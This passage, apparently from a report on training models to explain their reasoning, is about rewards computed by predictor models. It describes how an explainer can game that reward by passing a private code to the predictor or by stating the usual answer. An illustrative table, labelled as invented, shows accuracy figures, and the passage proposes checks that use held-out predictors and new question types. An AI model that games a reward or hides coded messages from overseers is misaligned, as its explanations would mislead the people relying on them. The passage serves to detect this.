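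Label leakage can return if every training question has the same form. A model that is always asked about the effect of a hint could end each explanation with "Without the hint, I would answer B." That statement is worth knowing if it's true, but it doesn't help answer a different question.

Testing with new predictors and new kinds of question can distinguish between these problems. In the invented example below, every predictor is right 60% of the time without explanations.

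| What the explainer has learned | Training predictor, familiar questions | New predictor, familiar questions | New predictor, new kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that apply generally | 85% | 83% | 77% |
| A private code | 85% | 61% | 60% |
| To state the answer to the usual question | 85% | 84% | 61% |

Testing explanations with a new predictor reveals the private code, but detecting the leaked answers requires new kinds of question, not just new examples of a familiar kind. Hase and Potts's cues against an answer are a good model for this second test because they keep the task the same but reverse the direction of the influence.

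The predictor must also need the explanation. If it can rely on its own knowledge of the task, good and bad explanations will earn nearly the same reward. The predictors that Poché and colleagues tested often seemed to rely on such knowledge. For their more general questions, Hase and Potts kept only cases in which the predictor and the target model disagreed about the correct answer, so the predictor had to rely on the reasoning. An engineer can check for the same problem by giving the predictor explanations from unrelated cases. If its accuracy barely falls, the reward is a poor measure of the explanations' quality.

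The held-out predictors should also differ in ability. If Karvonen and colleagues had tested their free-text explanations only on weak predictors, the training would have looked successful.
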